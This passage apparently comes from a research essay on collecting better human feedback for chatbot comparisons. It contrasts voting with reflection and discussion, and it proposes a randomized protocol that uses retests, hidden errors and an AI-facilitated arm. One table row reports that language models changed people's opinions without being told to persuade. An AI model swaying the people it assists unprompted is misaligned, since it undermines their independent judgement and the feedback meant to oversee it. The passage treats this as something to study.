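Combining several people's first answers worked better than using one person's second answer, but a vote on second answers worked best. Reflection therefore seems to have removed some errors that voting alone did not. However, the vote on second answers used twice as many answers, and the researchers did not compare it with a vote on ten first answers. These tasks also have correct answers, which many comparisons of chatbot answers lack.

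Discussion has a clearer advantage when different people hold different pieces of information. Researchers study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the best option is apparent only if group members pool what they know, so a vote among people who haven't shared their information can easily fail. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports such an experiment with 1,475 people in 281 groups. An AI facilitator led them to share more information but did not significantly improve their decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with an AI facilitator chose the correct candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without one. Discussion can correct errors that averaging cannot, but not reliably.

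Averaging across people also does little to help a developer who wants a personal assistant to follow one user's preferences. Instead of asking that user to reflect for an hour, the developer could ask the same question several times on different days. This would reduce random errors but would not correct a misunderstanding that the user repeats.

### A protocol for testing deliberated feedback

The most useful comparisons to start with are those that require value judgements or on which annotators disagree when judging quickly. Developers could use the randomized design described at the start, assigning annotators to judge quickly, to spend longer alone with a written briefing, or to discuss the comparisons with the same briefing for the same longer time. Everyone would answer privately, with "no preference" as an option, and answer again one week and four months later.

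Several groups would discuss each set of comparisons, with different facilitators and independently written briefings. Any groups with an AI facilitator would form a separate arm, so that developers could compare its effect with that of a human. Developers would also spend as much on extra quick judgements as on the discussions, and hide factual errors near the end of some answers to test whether people catch more of them in discussions or in quick judgements.

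| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| An arm that reflects alone | Evidence: extra time lowered stated willingness to pay, and reading accounted for much of what people learned about medical evidence |
| Several groups, facilitators and briefings | Evidence that groups and facilitators can change answers; inference that different briefings would too |
| A separate arm for AI facilitation | Evidence: language models changed opinions without instructions to persuade |
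| Retests after a week and four months | Partly evidence: memory of survey answers fades over months, but the best interval for chatbot comparisons is unknown |
| New wording for a random half at the last retest | Evidence: some annotators gave equivalent prompts very different ratings |
| Hidden errors near the end of answers | Inference: annotators skip these passages, but discussion may not make them read further |
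| Deliberation only on difficult comparisons | Inference from the cost of time and the instability of weak preferences |

Swapping the left and right answers at each retest would stop people from just choosing the same side again. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports using delayed repeats with the order reversed to check ratings of how similar two answers are, so the method is practical.

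The main result would be the share of choices that people repeat between the two retests. If all repeated comparisons were independent, each arm would need about 300, four times as many as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 68% to 78%. Thirty people per arm could provide these by judging ten pairs each, but answers from the same person or group are related, so a real trial would need considerably more people.
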